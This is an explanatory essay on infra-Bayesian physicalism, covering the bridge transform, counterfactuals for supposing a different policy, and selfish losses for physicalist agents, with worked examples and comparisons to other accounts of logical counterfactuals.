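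They acknowledge that their case for the definition rests mostly on such mathematical properties rather than on the intuitive idea behind it. In a discussion with Kosoy, one critic accepted that the theory gives consistent answers but could not see how to reach it from ordinary intuitions about when a physical process carries out a procedure. Kosoy replied that she judges a philosophical claim by whether it leads to an elegant theory that meets reasonable requirements and fits with other well-supported theories. By that standard, a list of requirements that only one transform could satisfy would be strong support. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* lists finding such requirements as a direction for future research.

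The transform is continuous only for finite sets, where a small change in the hypothesis produces a small change in Br(Θ). For infinite sets, a small change in the hypothesis can produce a large change in Br(Θ). Suppose a needle stays at zero if a program outputs 0 and moves a distance d if it outputs 1. If d is greater than zero, however small, the needle's position reveals the output, so the universe runs the program. If d is zero, the position reveals nothing. Kosoy and Appel expect a weaker form of continuity to hold for infinite sets.

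### Why the number of copies has no meaning

Suppose two identical robots are in two identical red rooms, each with its own perfect camera. Either both prints show a left arm or both show a right arm. If both show a left arm, the largest possible α is {y₁, y₂}, the same as with one robot. The set α does not record how many robots there are or where they are.

This is a position in anthropics, the study of how to reason from the fact of one's own existence. If one universe contains one person like you and another contains ten, some people hold that you should consider yourself ten times as likely to be in the second, while others hold that the number makes no difference. Kosoy told AXRP that for a physicalist agent the number is not well defined. A hypothesis can imply that the agent exists, or give a probability that it does, but it cannot imply that the agent exists ten times with the same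 history.

She argued for this by asking what counts as a copy. An AI running on two servers in different rooms seems to be two copies, and moving the servers into the same room should not change that. But one could also build a single computer that calculates every byte twice to guard against errors from cosmic rays, or one with thicker wires, so that more matter carries out each step. Somewhere in this series two copies become one, and there is no obvious place to draw the line.

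The argument shows that the number of copies has no sharp boundary, which is weaker than showing that there is no such number. The word "heap" has no sharp boundary either, yet there are clear cases of two heaps. The argument is more persuasive against theories that multiply a probability or a loss by the number of copies, because they require an exact number in every case, including the computer with thick wires.

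Extra copies can still matter indirectly, by leaving more evidence. With three independent prints instead of one, each right 90% of the time, the total variation distance rises from 0.8 to 0.944, so the upper probability that the universe does not run the program falls from 0.2 to 0.056. But three photographs of one robot give the same result as one photograph of each of three robots. Once the evidence is conclusive, further copies add nothing.

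Copies that see different things are separate, because each input has its own entry in the list of computations. If one robot is in the red room and another is in the green room, and both leave reliable traces, the universe runs G on both inputs. Kosoy accepts that in this sense there are two copies of the agent.

### Why the agent can never rule a program out

In the red-room example with the perfect camera, Br(Θ) allows α = {y₁, y₂}, which leaves G's output on the green room undetermined, but it also allows {y₁} and {y₂}, each of which determines that output. So the transform does not rule out that G runs on the green room, even though nothing in the hypothesis would make it do so.

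In general, if Br(Θ) allows a triple, it also allows the same triple with any smaller α that still contains y. With a smaller α, the deletion step removes more weight, so the second condition is easier to meet. α can always shrink to the single list y, which means that the universe runs every program. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism proofs part I* uses this extreme case to prove that the transform preserves the original hypothesis. Pairing each y with the set {y} always gives a member of Br(Θ), and dropping α then gives back the original contribution.

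The informal reason is that any description of the universe may leave something out. Kosoy pointed out on AXRP that a hypothesis stated in terms of quantum fields may be a coarse description of something finer, and that the finer structure could be running programs that leave no trace in the fields. A better description might always add more detail, so the agent can never be sure that it has found every program.

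Extra detail in the physical state can reveal a computation. In the unreliable camera example, the state has so far included only what the print shows. Suppose it also includes whether the print is reversed. If G outputs "left", the print is either ordinary and shows a left arm or reversed and shows a right arm. If G outputs "right", the print is either ordinary and shows a right arm or reversed and shows a left arm. These two cases have no state in common, so the total variation distance is 1 and the universe certainly runs the program. This is consistent with the earlier result that the probability of its not running was at most 0.2.

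Kosoy and Appel proved that this kind of agreement always holds. Adding detail to the physical states, or removing contributions from the hypothesis, can rule out possibilities in Br(Θ) but never introduce new ones. If the added detail depends on programs only through what the hypothesis already describes, it doesn't change which programs the universe runs. For example, a photocopy of the print adds no information about G.

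The drawback of this consistency is that the agent can be certain that a program runs, but can at best have Knightian uncertainty about whether a program does not run. An agent that judges by the worst case must then assume that every program it would prefer not to be running is running, which restricts which loss functions it can usefully have.

### The conservative bridge transform

In April 2025, Marcus Ogren published a version of the transform without this restriction in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, crediting Kosoy with the mathematics. The post calls the original the liberal bridge transform and the new one the conservative bridge transform. Kosoy's intuition for the new version is that a program runs only if the hypothesis contains a reason why it must.

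The construction starts from the liberal transform and keeps only its maximal members, the contributions in which one cannot enlarge any α or add any weight without leaving Br(Θ). These alone may not satisfy the second condition, so the construction then applies every replacement rule s to them, with the same deletion step as before. Finally, it adds all mixtures, limits and smaller contributions, so that the result is again a closed convex set of the usual kind.

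With the perfect camera, a left-arm print is now possible only with α = {y₁, y₂}, and a right-arm print only with {y₃, y₄}. Four of the original eight triples remain. The universe still runs G on the red room, and the agent can now be certain that it does not run G on the green room. With the unreliable camera, the liberal transform allows any probability from 0 to 0.2 that the program does not run. Under the conservative transform, every full distribution makes that probability exactly 0.2.

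The new version also permits more hypotheses. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* defines a computationalist hypothesis as a belief about pairs (y, α) that satisfies analogues of the two conditions. These rule out confidence in a program's output unless the universe runs the program. For example, if a hypothesis allows a case in which the physical world leaves three lists open and the first is correct, it must also allow the cases in which the second or the third is correct. The conservative transform can produce every computationalist hypothesis, but the liberal one produces only those under which every program might be running. Applying the conservative transform again to a computationalist hypothesis, with α as the physical state, leaves it unchanged.

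Under these hypotheses, some programs still cannot run without others. Suppose that the agent enters the red room only if a program finds that 91 is prime, and that the universe runs G on the red room exactly in that case. Then the universe must also run the primality test, because whether G runs reveals the test's output. If the deciding program has more than two possible outputs, the universe may run it only in part, determining no more of its output than the decision requires.

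The drawback is that more information no longer always narrows down the possibilities. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* gives an example with one physical state and two computational universes, 1 and 2. A hypothesis that contains no information allows both. The largest α is then {1, 2}, and under the conservative transform it is certain that the physical world settles nothing about computations. If the agent then adopts a more informative hypothesis, under which 1 is correct, the conservative transform gives α = {1}, which it had previously excluded. The liberal transform included this possibility from the start.

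Adding detail to the physical states causes the same problem. In the case of the unreliable camera, the conservative transform gives a probability of exactly 0.2 that the program does not run. Once the physical states include whether the print is reversed, this probability falls to 0. The first answer was therefore wrong, not just vague, even though the hypothesis's description of the universe was correct but incomplete.

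In 2021, Kosoy and Appel considered keeping only the maximal members. They noted that this would break these properties and expected it to harm the agent's ability to learn. Nobody has yet proved how serious the harm is, because the theory has no general results about learning for either version. Kosoy still thinks the original restriction reflects something true about learning. In her view, an agent can learn that a program is running but can never learn with confidence that one is not, and this limits the guarantees that any version of the theory can offer.

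## Supposing a different policy

The bridge transform gives the agent a belief about pairs (y, α), where y is a list of program outputs and α is the set of lists that the physical world does not rule out. To compare policies, the agent has to use this belief to work out what it would lose if it followed each policy π. To do this, Kosoy and Appel pick out the pairs that are consistent with following π, keep only the contributions that put all their weight on those pairs, and take the worst expected loss that remains.

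Let Λ be the belief about pairs and C(π) the set of pairs consistent with π. The counterfactual is Λ ∩ ⊤_C(π), where ⊤_C(π) contains every contribution that puts no weight outside C(π). Most of the difficulty is deciding which pairs belong in C(π).

The remaining weights are not scaled back up to one, so if only 0.4 of a contribution's weight is consistent with π, that part keeps a weight of 0.4. In the proofs, Kosoy instead keeps every contribution whole but counts the loss as zero on every pair outside C(π). The two rules give the same result, provided losses are never negative, because an ultradistribution contains every smaller version of its members, so whatever is left of a contribution after the deletion was already in Λ.

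### Why a hypothesis must not predict the agent

Suppose an agent in the red room loses 0.3 if it raises its left arm and 0.8 if it raises its right arm, so it should raise the left. The table shows what the rule recommends under four beliefs about the agent's own output.

| Belief about the agent's output | Loss supposing left | Loss supposing right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completely open | 0.3 | 0.8 | left |
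| Left has a probability between 0.5 and 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.4 | left |
| Left has a probability of exactly 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.08 | right |
| Certainly left | 0.3 | 0 | right |

Each entry is the loss for that arm multiplied by the highest probability that the belief allows for it. In the last row, the belief assigns zero probability to "right", so supposing "right" leaves no probability, and the impossible act looks perfect because its expected loss is zero. The agent therefore raises its right arm, which is the worse choice and also makes the belief false. The third row has a milder form of the same fault, since an act seems to have a low loss merely because it is unlikely under the hypothesis.

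Dividing by the remaining weight, as conditional probability does, would correct the third row but give 0/0 in the last, the same failure that Demski and Garrabrant describe. Only the first row gives the true loss for both arms, because its belief contains one distribution certain of "left" and another certain of "right". This is why a hypothesis needs Knightian uncertainty about the agent's own output.

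Kosoy calls the degenerate case Nirvana. In earlier infra-Bayesian work, nirvana is an imaginary perfect outcome, and the worst-case chooser is called Murphy. *Proofs Section 2.3 (Updates, Decision Theory)* removes nirvana outcomes during an update because Murphy will not select them. The same reasoning explains the first row of the table. When the agent supposes "right", the distribution that assigns probability 1 to "left" has a loss of zero, so the worst-case rule selects the distribution that assigns probability 1 to "right" instead. A perfect outcome misleads the agent only when the set contains nothing worse.

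A single distribution avoids the problem in one special case, when it gives every policy the same probability whatever else is true. It then shrinks all the losses by the same factor and keeps their order. But this would not make ordinary Bayesian hypotheses workable, because under a single distribution the bridge transform counts every program as running.

### The naive counterfactual

The obvious way to define C(π) is to require that the agent's program behave like π everywhere:

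C_naive(π) = all pairs (y, α) such that G_y(h) = π(h) for every history h.

Here G_y(h) is the action that the list y assigns to the agent's program on history h. The set α does not affect whether a pair qualifies. This is the natural translation of updateless decision theory, which would suppose that G and π are the same function.

Kosoy and Appel object to the words "every history". A history is only an input, so anyone with a copy of the program can run it on a record of events that never took place. The copy then acts on false memories, and its action may have consequences. Under the naive definition, the agent has to take such copies into account when it chooses its policy.

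They reject this because it undermines learning. Suppose an agent runs an experiment to find out which of two levers is safe, and remembers the result. If its choice must also take into account copies that someone started with an invented memory of the same result, the agent can no longer choose a lever from the memory alone. The best response also depends on how many such copies its hypotheses include and what follows from them. Kosoy told AXRP that such an agent cannot learn anything with certainty, because it cannot rely on its memory being true.

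### The fair counterfactual

The fair counterfactual imposes π only on histories for which the agent takes responsibility. For a given pair (y, α), call the set of these histories H(y, α). A history h belongs to it if it meets two conditions:

1. *Memory.* For every action recorded in h, all the lists in α agree that G returns that action when run on the part of h that comes before it.
2. *Computer.* At least one destiny that begins with h is consistent with y.

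The definition is then

C_fair(π) = all pairs (y, α) such that G_y(h) = π(h) for every h in H(y, α).

For the history "pressed a, heard a bell, pressed b, heard a buzzer", the memory condition requires all the lists in α to agree that G returns a on the empty history and b on the history "pressed a, heard a bell". This means the universe must have run G on both of these earlier histories, and G must have done what the memory records. The universe need not run G on the full history, because the agent is still deciding that step.

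A memory can fail this test in two ways. The universe may never have run the earlier steps, and the program started with the whole record already in place. Or the universe may have run them, but G returned a different action from the one recorded, so the record contains an action the agent would not have taken. The empty history passes automatically because it records no actions.

The interviewer on AXRP asked whether sleep or a general anaesthetic would break the chain. Kosoy said it would not, because the continuity is logical rather than physical. The program's input is a sequence of actions and observations, and nothing is missing from that sequence if it resumes where it left off.

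The memory condition applies only to actions, so a history can count as real even if its observations are false. Once the universe has run G on the empty history and G has returned a, the history "pressed a, heard a bell" counts as real even if there was no bell. The earlier step can have taken place anywhere, because α does not record locations. If someone simulates the agent from the beginning and runs every step, the simulated agent's memories fully meet the condition. The agent then takes responsibility for what the simulation does, which matters when a predictor works by simulating the agent.

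The computer condition concerns the machine on which the agent can run programs. The answers recorded from this machine must agree with the list y, whether or not y is correct. Suppose the agent asked the machine whether 91 is prime, and its history records the answer "yes". If y gives the answer "no", no destiny that begins with this history is consistent with y, so under y the agent takes no responsibility for what it does next. If y wrongly lists 91 as prime, the same history meets the condition.

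Both conditions apply to the history as a whole. One false report, or one missing step, also removes every later history that contains it.

### A real memory and a false one

A small calculation shows how the two definitions can lead to opposite choices. An agent can press button a or button b, and it remembers having pressed a and heard a bell. It must now choose what to press next. Its loss is 0 if a song then plays for Alice and 1 if it does not. (Strictly, the loss is 0 if the universe runs Alice's program on an input that records the song.)

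The agent's prior contains two hypotheses, each of which leaves the agent's outputs completely open:

- With weight 0.4, the memory is real. The universe ran G on the empty history, G returned a, and the bell rang. Pressing a now plays the song, so a costs 0 and b costs 1.
- With weight 0.6, a prankster has started the program with this memory already in place, and the universe never ran the earlier step. The buttons are reversed, so a costs 1 and b costs 0.

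| Rule and supposed action | Loss if the memory is real | Loss if it is false | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, press a | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Naive, press b | 1 | 0 | **0.4** |
| Fair, press a | 0 | 1 | **0.6** |
| Fair, press b | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |

The naive rule imposes the supposed action under both hypotheses and recommends b. Under the fair rule, the prankster's hypothesis allows an α that contains some lists on which G returns a on the empty history and some on which it returns b. The memory condition fails for that α, so the policy does not apply to the remembered history. The agent's output there is not fixed, and in the worst case it presses a and loses 1, whichever action the agent is supposing. That adds 0.6 to both totals, so they differ only under the hypothesis that the memory is real, which favours a.

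The bridge transform also allows smaller sets α, on which the universe did run the earlier step, but these do not change the result. As Kosoy notes in the proofs, a larger α makes the memory condition harder to meet, so fewer histories qualify and the policy constrains less. The larger α therefore never gives a lower loss here, and the worst case can be taken there.

The prankster's copy runs the same program as the agent, so if that program presses b, it does so in both cases, and the average loss is 0.4. The figure of 1.0 is therefore not a forecast of what would happen to an agent that pressed b. Judged by its own prior, the agent that follows the fair rule gives up 0.2. It accepts this so that it can treat its memory as a guide to action.

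If the weight on the real memory is p, then under the fair rule the loss is 1 − p for a and 1 for b, so a is better whenever p is greater than zero. Under the naive rule the losses are 1 − p and p, so a is better only when p is more than one half. The fair rule therefore makes the agent act as though its memory were real even when, under its hypotheses, it almost certainly is not.

The computer condition works in the same way. Suppose the agent asks its computer whether a program outputs 0 or 1, then bets on the answer and loses 1 if it is wrong. The computer works with weight 0.1 and reports the opposite of the truth with weight 0.9. Under the naive rule, believing the report gives a loss of 0.9 and betting against it gives a loss of 0.1. Under the fair rule, the policy does not apply after a false report, so the broken computer adds 0.9 to the loss in both cases. Believing the report still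 gives a loss of 0.9, but betting against it now gives 1.0, so the agent believes the report despite the 0.9 weight on its being false. This strong trust extends only to the computer that the theory assumes the agent has. A pocket calculator's display is an ordinary observation, which a hypothesis can treat as unreliable.

The outcome of the button example is sensitive to its details. If the prankster's world also contains a robot that started normally and pressed a, then the universe has run the earlier step. The false memory therefore meets the condition, and the fair rule recommends b, as the naive rule does.

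The other change replaces the two hypotheses with a single one, in which a random event makes the memory real with probability 0.4, whatever the agent's program outputs. In the table, the worst case could pair the real memory with a program that presses b and the false memory with a program that presses a. Under the single hypothesis, the same list of outputs has to cover both outcomes of the random event. When the agent supposes b, a list on which G presses b loses 0.4, all of it from the real memory. A list on which G presses a loses 0.6 from the false memory, and the rule deletes that list's weight on the real memory. The worst case is therefore 0.6, the same as the loss from supposing a, so the agent is indifferent between the buttons under the fair rule. It seems odd that the choice depends on whether the uncertainty is between hypotheses or inside one of them.

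### The evidence for the fair definition

Kosoy and Appel called the fair definition tentative when they published it, because they had only one result in its favour. The result was that C_fair(π) depends only on what π does on histories that π itself could produce. If two policies differ only in how they respond to memories of acts they would never have performed, the fair definition therefore treats them as the same policy.

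To prove this, take a pair (y, α) in C_fair(π) and a history h for which the agent takes responsibility. In every list in α, G performs the actions recorded in h, and y is one of those lists. Every earlier part of h also meets both conditions, so π must match y at each of those points. π would therefore have taken every action in h, so the comparison never includes a history that contradicts π.

The fair definition makes far fewer distinctions than the naive one. The agent in the earlier example acts three times and has 21 possible histories. With two possible actions after each, there are 2²¹ = 2,097,152 policies, and the naive definition assigns a different set of pairs to each. But any one policy can produce only seven of the 21 histories: the empty one, two with a single observation and four with two. The fair definition therefore distinguishes at most 2⁷ = 128 cases.

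The result is a reasonable check, since it would be strange if an agent's prospects depended on its response to a past that its own policy rules out. It is also weak evidence. The proof would work without the computer condition, so it gives no reason to include that condition. It also doesn't show that an agent using the fair rule will learn anything. Kosoy told AXRP she hoped to prove that if an experiment reveals which universe the agent is in, and the agent loses nothing by performing it, the agent should do as well as if it had known from the start. She and Appel had not proved such a bound, and Kosoy later proposed a different counterfactual designed around learning.

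### Other accounts of logical counterfactuals

A logical counterfactual asks what would follow if a mathematical truth were false. Supposing that a fixed program returns something other than its actual output is one example. Jessica Taylor argues in *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* that the idea is unsatisfactory. Nobody has given a good account of it, and in a sense nobody could, because reasoning long enough about an incoherent world leads to a contradiction.

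In counterfactual nonrealism, one of Taylor's alternatives, the agent is uncertain about which action it will take, believes that it controls the choice, and asks what necessarily follows from each action. This resembles the reasoning of the program with the $5 and $10 bills, and it needs some protection against the same trap. A standard protection is the "chicken rule", under which an agent that proves it will take some action immediately takes a different one. According to the discussion of *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*, this rule fails on Troll Bridge, a puzzle in which a troll punishes an agent for crossing a bridge if the agent's decision to cross was based on bad reasoning.

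Nirvana has much the same effect as the chicken rule, because if a hypothesis makes it certain that the agent will raise its left arm, raising the right arm appears to incur no loss. But Kosoy and Appel keep the agent's reasoning sound by requiring the hypothesis to leave the agent's output open, not by relying on this effect.

Taylor's other alternative is policy-dependent source code. For example, a robot might have program A, which turns left at a junction. To consider what would happen if it turned right, it imagines having a different program, B, which turns right. This imagined world is consistent even if the robot can prove that A turns left, because a robot that turned right would conclude that its program was not A. The spurious proofs therefore no longer mislead the program with the $5 and $10 bills, and Taylor considers the chicken rule unnecessary.

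A drawback is that the supposition also requires a different past. If the robot's program is B, then its programmers must have written B, and something must have led them to do so. Taylor accepts this and expects the chain of causes to end in different initial conditions, different random events or even different laws of physics.

Abram Demski replied that such worlds may be too unlike the real one to guide a decision. Suppose a robot has faced the same junction many times and has always found $10 on the left and $5 on the right. A program that would still turn right after that experience probably comes from an unusual world, perhaps one where the right-hand path usually holds $100. The robot might then turn right for a reward that exists only in that imagined world.

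Demski also sketched how this could go wrong repeatedly. Some programs turn right whenever right turns make up no more than a tenth of their past turns, and otherwise turn left. If a world containing such a program is very rewarding, turning right looks attractive whenever the robot's share of right turns falls to a tenth. The robot might then never learn to turn left more than 90% of the time. Demski conceded that this was a loose argument about a theory with no exact decision procedure.

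Taylor answered that if a program is known to maximize some quantity, and turning left clearly gives more of it, then a world in which that program turns right is even harder to make sense of than a world in which the robot has a different program. Demski found the proposal more plausible after the exchange but still expected it to fail on the same problem. Taylor claimed only that the proposal faced no obstacle as basic as logical contradiction, and did not regard it as a finished theory.

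Infra-Bayesian physicalism keeps the program fixed and varies its output, which is the option Taylor rejects. It avoids the contradiction because a wrong entry in a list of outputs implies nothing by itself. It also avoids Demski's objection, because supposing that G turns right does not require supposing a different history of programming. If the agent's hypothesis is that the right-hand path holds $5 whatever G returns, the path still holds $5 under this supposition.

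This theory still needs something to determine what else changes along with G's output, and its hypotheses do that. Taylor's proposal has a comparable gap because it does not specify which alternative program the robot should imagine having. An obvious candidate is a copy of A with a special exception for the current junction, but Taylor regards many such exceptions as "stupid" and admits that a problem like Troll Bridge could penalize them.

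Another reader in the discussion of *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* described an approach associated with the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Someone who knows that a vase broke and wet the floor may ask whether the floor would be dry if the vase had not broken. Adding "the vase did not break" to what they know produces a contradiction, so Pearl's approach first removes the fact that the vase broke, along with anything that implies it, and then adds the supposition. There is usually more than one way to do the removal, and different removals can give different answers.

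Kosoy and Appel don't need to remove any fact about the agent's output, because a suitable hypothesis never contains one. But they face a similar choice about how far a supposition should extend, and the naive and fair definitions are two options.

Neither definition refers to causes. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* describes these agents as using functional decision theory, in which an agent chooses as though it were setting the output of its program wherever that program runs. According to the post, a version built on causal decision theory would be considerably more complicated because it would have to describe what time or a cause is. A physicalist hypothesis needs neither notion because each of its physical states covers the whole history of the universe. Supposing a different policy can therefore change what the agent expects about the past as easily as about the future,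 if the hypothesis makes both depend on G.

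## Losses that refer to the agent's own histories

When the agent supposes a policy, it is left with a set of contributions over pairs (y, α). To compare policies, it needs a number for each pair, which the loss function L provides. L depends only on y and α, not on the physical state.

Kosoy and Appel considered a less radical option. An agent that wants paperclips could require every hypothesis to include a translation from the hypothesis's own physical states into a fixed vocabulary that mentions paperclips. But this translation would be another bridge rule, and it would bring back the problem of the towel over the camera. Once a hypothesis contains the translation, "all the paperclips are red" is a short phrase, so a rival hypothesis in which the fine-structure constant doubles when all the paperclips are red is only a few bits longer.

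A physicalist agent that wants paperclips needs a model of physics in which paperclips can be defined. It then prefers the universe to run this model's computations with many paperclips in them. As Kosoy acknowledged on AXRP, this commits the agent to treating a simulation of a thing as equal to the thing. No loss function L will suit someone who thinks that a simulated paperclip is not a paperclip. The interviewer imagined a quantum universe that simulates a classical world and a classical universe that simulates a quantum world. L cannot distinguish the two if they run the same programs, nor can it express a preference for chairs if physics is classical and sofas if it is quantum. Kosoy said that people might find this objectionable or liberating.

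### "My happiness" and "Alice's happiness"

"My happiness" refers to a different program for each agent, unlike "Alice's happiness". Kosoy and Appel therefore let L take the agent's code as a further argument, given as the entries ⌜G(h)⌝. L can look up these entries in y and check whether the lists in α agree about them.

Suppose that two robots have different programs, G and G′, and that each one's loss depends on the room it sees and the arm it raises:

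| | Left arm | Right arm |
|---|---|---|
| Red room | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Green room | 0.4 | 0.9 |

The universe runs G on the red room, where it outputs "left", and G′ on the green room, where it outputs "right". The selfish loss is 0.2 when the argument is G's entries and 0.9 when it is those of G′, although y and α are the same. If both robots care only about Alice, changing the argument does not change the loss.

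*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* counts it as an advantage that all physicalist agents have losses over the same domain, because this makes it easy to define what it means for two agents to have the same goal. The rewards of two cartesian agents can't be compared directly because they are functions of different actions and observations. But physicalist losses can be compared this way only after each agent's code has been filled in. Two selfish agents have the same formula with a blank for the code, yet they may compete for the red room. For a machine to adopt a person's goals, the blank has to contain the person's code. If it contained the machine's code, "my happiness" would mean the machine's own experiences.

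A selfish loss also determines which changes to its program the agent survives. Suppose G′ is G with an extra line that has no effect, and the agent's hypotheses treat the two programs as equivalent. Then any α that settles the output of one also settles the output of the other, so the experiences of G′ count as the agent's own. But if a change alters what the program does, G's history stops when the new program takes over. Kosoy told AXRP that one can view modification as a special case of destruction, and the selfish loss treats such a change that way.

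### Experienced histories

A cartesian agent's selfish loss is a function ℓ(d) that assigns a number to each destiny d, a complete sequence of actions and observations. To turn ℓ into a function of (y, α), Kosoy and Appel first identify what the agent experiences. An experienced history is a history h followed by an action a that meets two conditions:

1. The agent takes responsibility for h under the fair counterfactual. This means that the universe has run every earlier step that h records, with the actions that h records, and that the computer's reports in h agree with y.
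2. All the lists in α agree that G returns a on h.

The second condition adds something that the fair counterfactual does not require, namely that the universe runs G on h itself.

In the two-room example, the lists y₁ to y₄ are left–left, left–right, right–left and right–right, with the red room first. If α = {y₁, y₂}, G outputs "left" for the red room in both lists, so "red, left" is an experienced history. The lists differ on the green room, so the agent has no experience there. If α = {y₁, y₄}, the lists differ on both rooms, and the agent experiences nothing.

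Whenever a history is experienced, so are all its earlier parts. The experienced histories therefore form a tree, which branches wherever the universe runs the program on different observations. Kosoy and Appel interpret the branches as different copies of the agent. If a branch stops before the time horizon, that copy has reached the end of its life.

### The physicalized selfish loss

Kosoy and Appel define the selfish loss of a physicalist agent as

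L_phys(y, α) = min over experienced histories ha of [max over destinies d that begin with ha of ℓ(d)].

Each experienced history gets the loss of the worst destiny that begins with it, and the overall loss is the lowest of these values. This means only the best-off experienced history counts, and it is evaluated as if it had continued in the worst possible way.

If there is only one copy and it lives to the time horizon, the formula gives the cartesian loss. Every experienced history is an initial part of a single destiny, d. The longest history is d itself, which has a loss of ℓ(d). Each shorter history can continue as d, so its worst continuation has a loss of at least ℓ(d). The minimum is therefore ℓ(d).

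The table applies the formula to the two rooms.

| What the universe runs | Manifest facts α | Experienced histories | Selfish loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| G on red only | {y₁, y₂} | red–left | 0.2 |
| G on red only | {y₃, y₄} | red–right | 0.7 |
| G on green only | {y₁, y₃} | green–left | 0.4 |
| G on green only | {y₂, y₄} | green–right | 0.9 |
| G on both | {y₁} | red–left, green–left | 0.2 |
| G on both | {y₂} | red–left, green–right | 0.2 |
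| G on both | {y₃} | red–right, green–left | 0.4 |
| G on both | {y₄} | red–right, green–right | 0.7 |
| G on neither | {y₁, y₂, y₃, y₄} | none | 0.9 |

When the universe runs G on both rooms, y₁ and y₂ have the same loss, because only the loss of the better-off copy, the one in the red room, counts. An agent that is certain G runs on both rooms therefore has no reason to raise its left arm in the green room, even though raising the right arm more than doubles the loss of the copy there.

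The tie disappears if the agent has any doubt that the universe runs the red room. Suppose it gives weight 0.9 to the hypothesis that the universe runs both rooms and 0.1 to the hypothesis that it runs only the green one. The policy of raising the left arm in both rooms then has a loss of 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.22. Switching to the right arm in the green room raises the loss to 0.27.

The best-off rule also makes the agent somewhat optimistic about quantum measurements, because the universe may run the agent's program on more than one outcome. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* compares the physicalist loss with the textbook calculation, in which each measurement has a single outcome. The physicalist loss typically gives more weight to the branches where the agent loses less.

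### Nonexistence and death

In the last row of the table, the agent experiences no histories, so the formula has nothing to take a minimum over and needs a convention. The natural choice is to treat such an agent as having an empty history. Every destiny begins with the empty history, so the loss is that of the worst destiny, here 0.9.

The loss for nonexistence must be finite, so the common convention that the minimum of an empty set is infinity would not work here. Consider again the camera that mirror-reverses one print in ten, with the green room left out, so that the worst destiny is "red, right" with a loss of 0.7. The probability that the universe does not run G can be as high as 0.2. If the agent raises its left arm, its worst-case expected loss is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.30. If it raises its right arm, the loss is 0.70. With an infinite loss for nonexistence, both totals would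 be infinite and the agent could not choose between them.

The worst continuation also determines the loss when the agent dies early. Suppose that after "red, left" the agent can have either a pleasant second day, for a total loss of 0.1, or a painful one, for a total loss of 0.8. If someone destroys the robot after the first day, its experienced history ends at "red, left", and its loss is 0.8, the same as if it had lived through the painful day. If the worst possible second day led to a total loss of only 0.15, dying after the first day would also give a loss of 0.15.

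### What the program would do on a history that never occurs

Since y has an entry for every history, L can also depend on what the agent would have done in situations that never arise. People have preferences of this kind. Someone may want to be a person who would return a lost wallet, even if they never find one.

For the agent in the two rooms, suppose L adds 0.5 to the selfish loss if y has G output "right" on the green room. If α = {y₁, y₂}, the universe runs G only on the red room, where G outputs "left". The selfish loss is 0.2 for both lists, but L is 0.2 for y₁ and 0.7 for y₂.

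The selfish loss uses almost none of this freedom. In the table, α alone determines the loss. The list y affects L_phys only because the computer's reports must agree with y. In *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, the agent has no separate computer, and its selfish loss does not depend on y.

In a later proposal about learning, Kosoy let the loss depend only on α, and warned that otherwise the choice of policy would matter even if the agent did not exist. In the two-room example, if α contains all four lists, the universe does not run G anywhere. The loss with the added 0.5 is still 0.9 for y₁ and 1.4 for y₂, so the agent has a reason to prefer one policy to another in a universe that does not contain it. This conflicts with the kind of guarantee Kosoy wanted, in which the allowed shortfall shrinks as the agent becomes less likely to exist. She thought a different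 counterfactual, or a more complicated way of weighting the shortfall, might also solve the problem.

The fair counterfactual already limits how far such preferences can affect the choice of policy. Suppose the agent pressed button a and heard a bell. The history "pressed a, heard a buzzer" never occurred, but the universe did run the step it records, so the supposed policy determines what G does there. A longer history, "pressed a, heard a buzzer, pressed b, heard a bell", records a step the universe may not have run. If it has not, the policy does not apply, and the loss assigned to G's output there gives the agent no reason to choose one policy over another. The policy therefore applies only to the histories the agent experiences and to those that add a single observation to what it has experienced.

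### Losses about other people

An agent can care about things it never observes. Kosoy and Appel build losses that depend on such things by adding unobserved states to the agent's history. A program T takes the current state, the agent's action and an action by "nature", which stands for anything else that affects the outcome, and returns the next state. A rule E specifies what the agent observes in each state. T has its own entries in y, as G does.

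A history that includes states is admissible if it meets three conditions:

1. Its actions and observations form an experienced history.
2. Each observation is the one that E gives for the state at that time.
3. For each step from one state to the next, all the lists in α agree that T returns the next state.

The loss has the same form as before. For each admissible history, the agent finds the loss of the worst possible continuation, and the overall loss is the lowest of these values. But a history is now admissible only if the universe runs T as well as G.

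This version still looks up G's entries. Kosoy and Appel also describe a version in which T takes only the state and nature's action, so the agent is not explicitly part of the history. The loss then refers to T alone. G's output can still affect the loss, but only if the agent's hypothesis links that output to which computations of T the universe runs.

Suppose Alice is calm and sits in a room that the agent cannot see. The program T takes her state and either a song or silence, and returns her next state. The loss is 0 if the universe runs T with the song and 1 if it runs T only with silence. Under one hypothesis, the song plays if G raises the left arm. Under another, a fair coin flip determines whether it plays. Neither hypothesis specifies the outputs of G or T.

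| Hypothesis | Loss supposing left | Loss supposing right |
|---|---|---|
| The left arm starts the song | 0 | 1 |
| A coin toss decides | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Under the hypothesis that the left arm starts the song, if the robot's program outputs "left", Alice hears it. Her physical state afterwards depends on what T outputs for the song, so the universe runs that computation and the loss is 0. If the program outputs "right", her state depends on what T outputs for silence, so the loss is 1. Under the hypothesis that a coin decides whether the song plays, the choice of arm makes no difference. Suppose another robot, with program G′, has the same loss but no connection to the music player. For that robot, the two arms always have equal losses, because nothing links the output of G′ to T.

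The hypothesis must not fix T's output for the song. If it did, the universe would count as running Alice's response whether or not the song played, so the loss would be 0 for either arm and the agent would have no reason to play the song. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* points out that one can know something about a computation's result without the universe running it, so knowing Alice well need not cause this problem. For example, if T returned a detailed description of Alice's state, the agent could know that she would enjoy the song without knowing the exact output. Several lists would then remain possible, and she would have the experience only if the song played.

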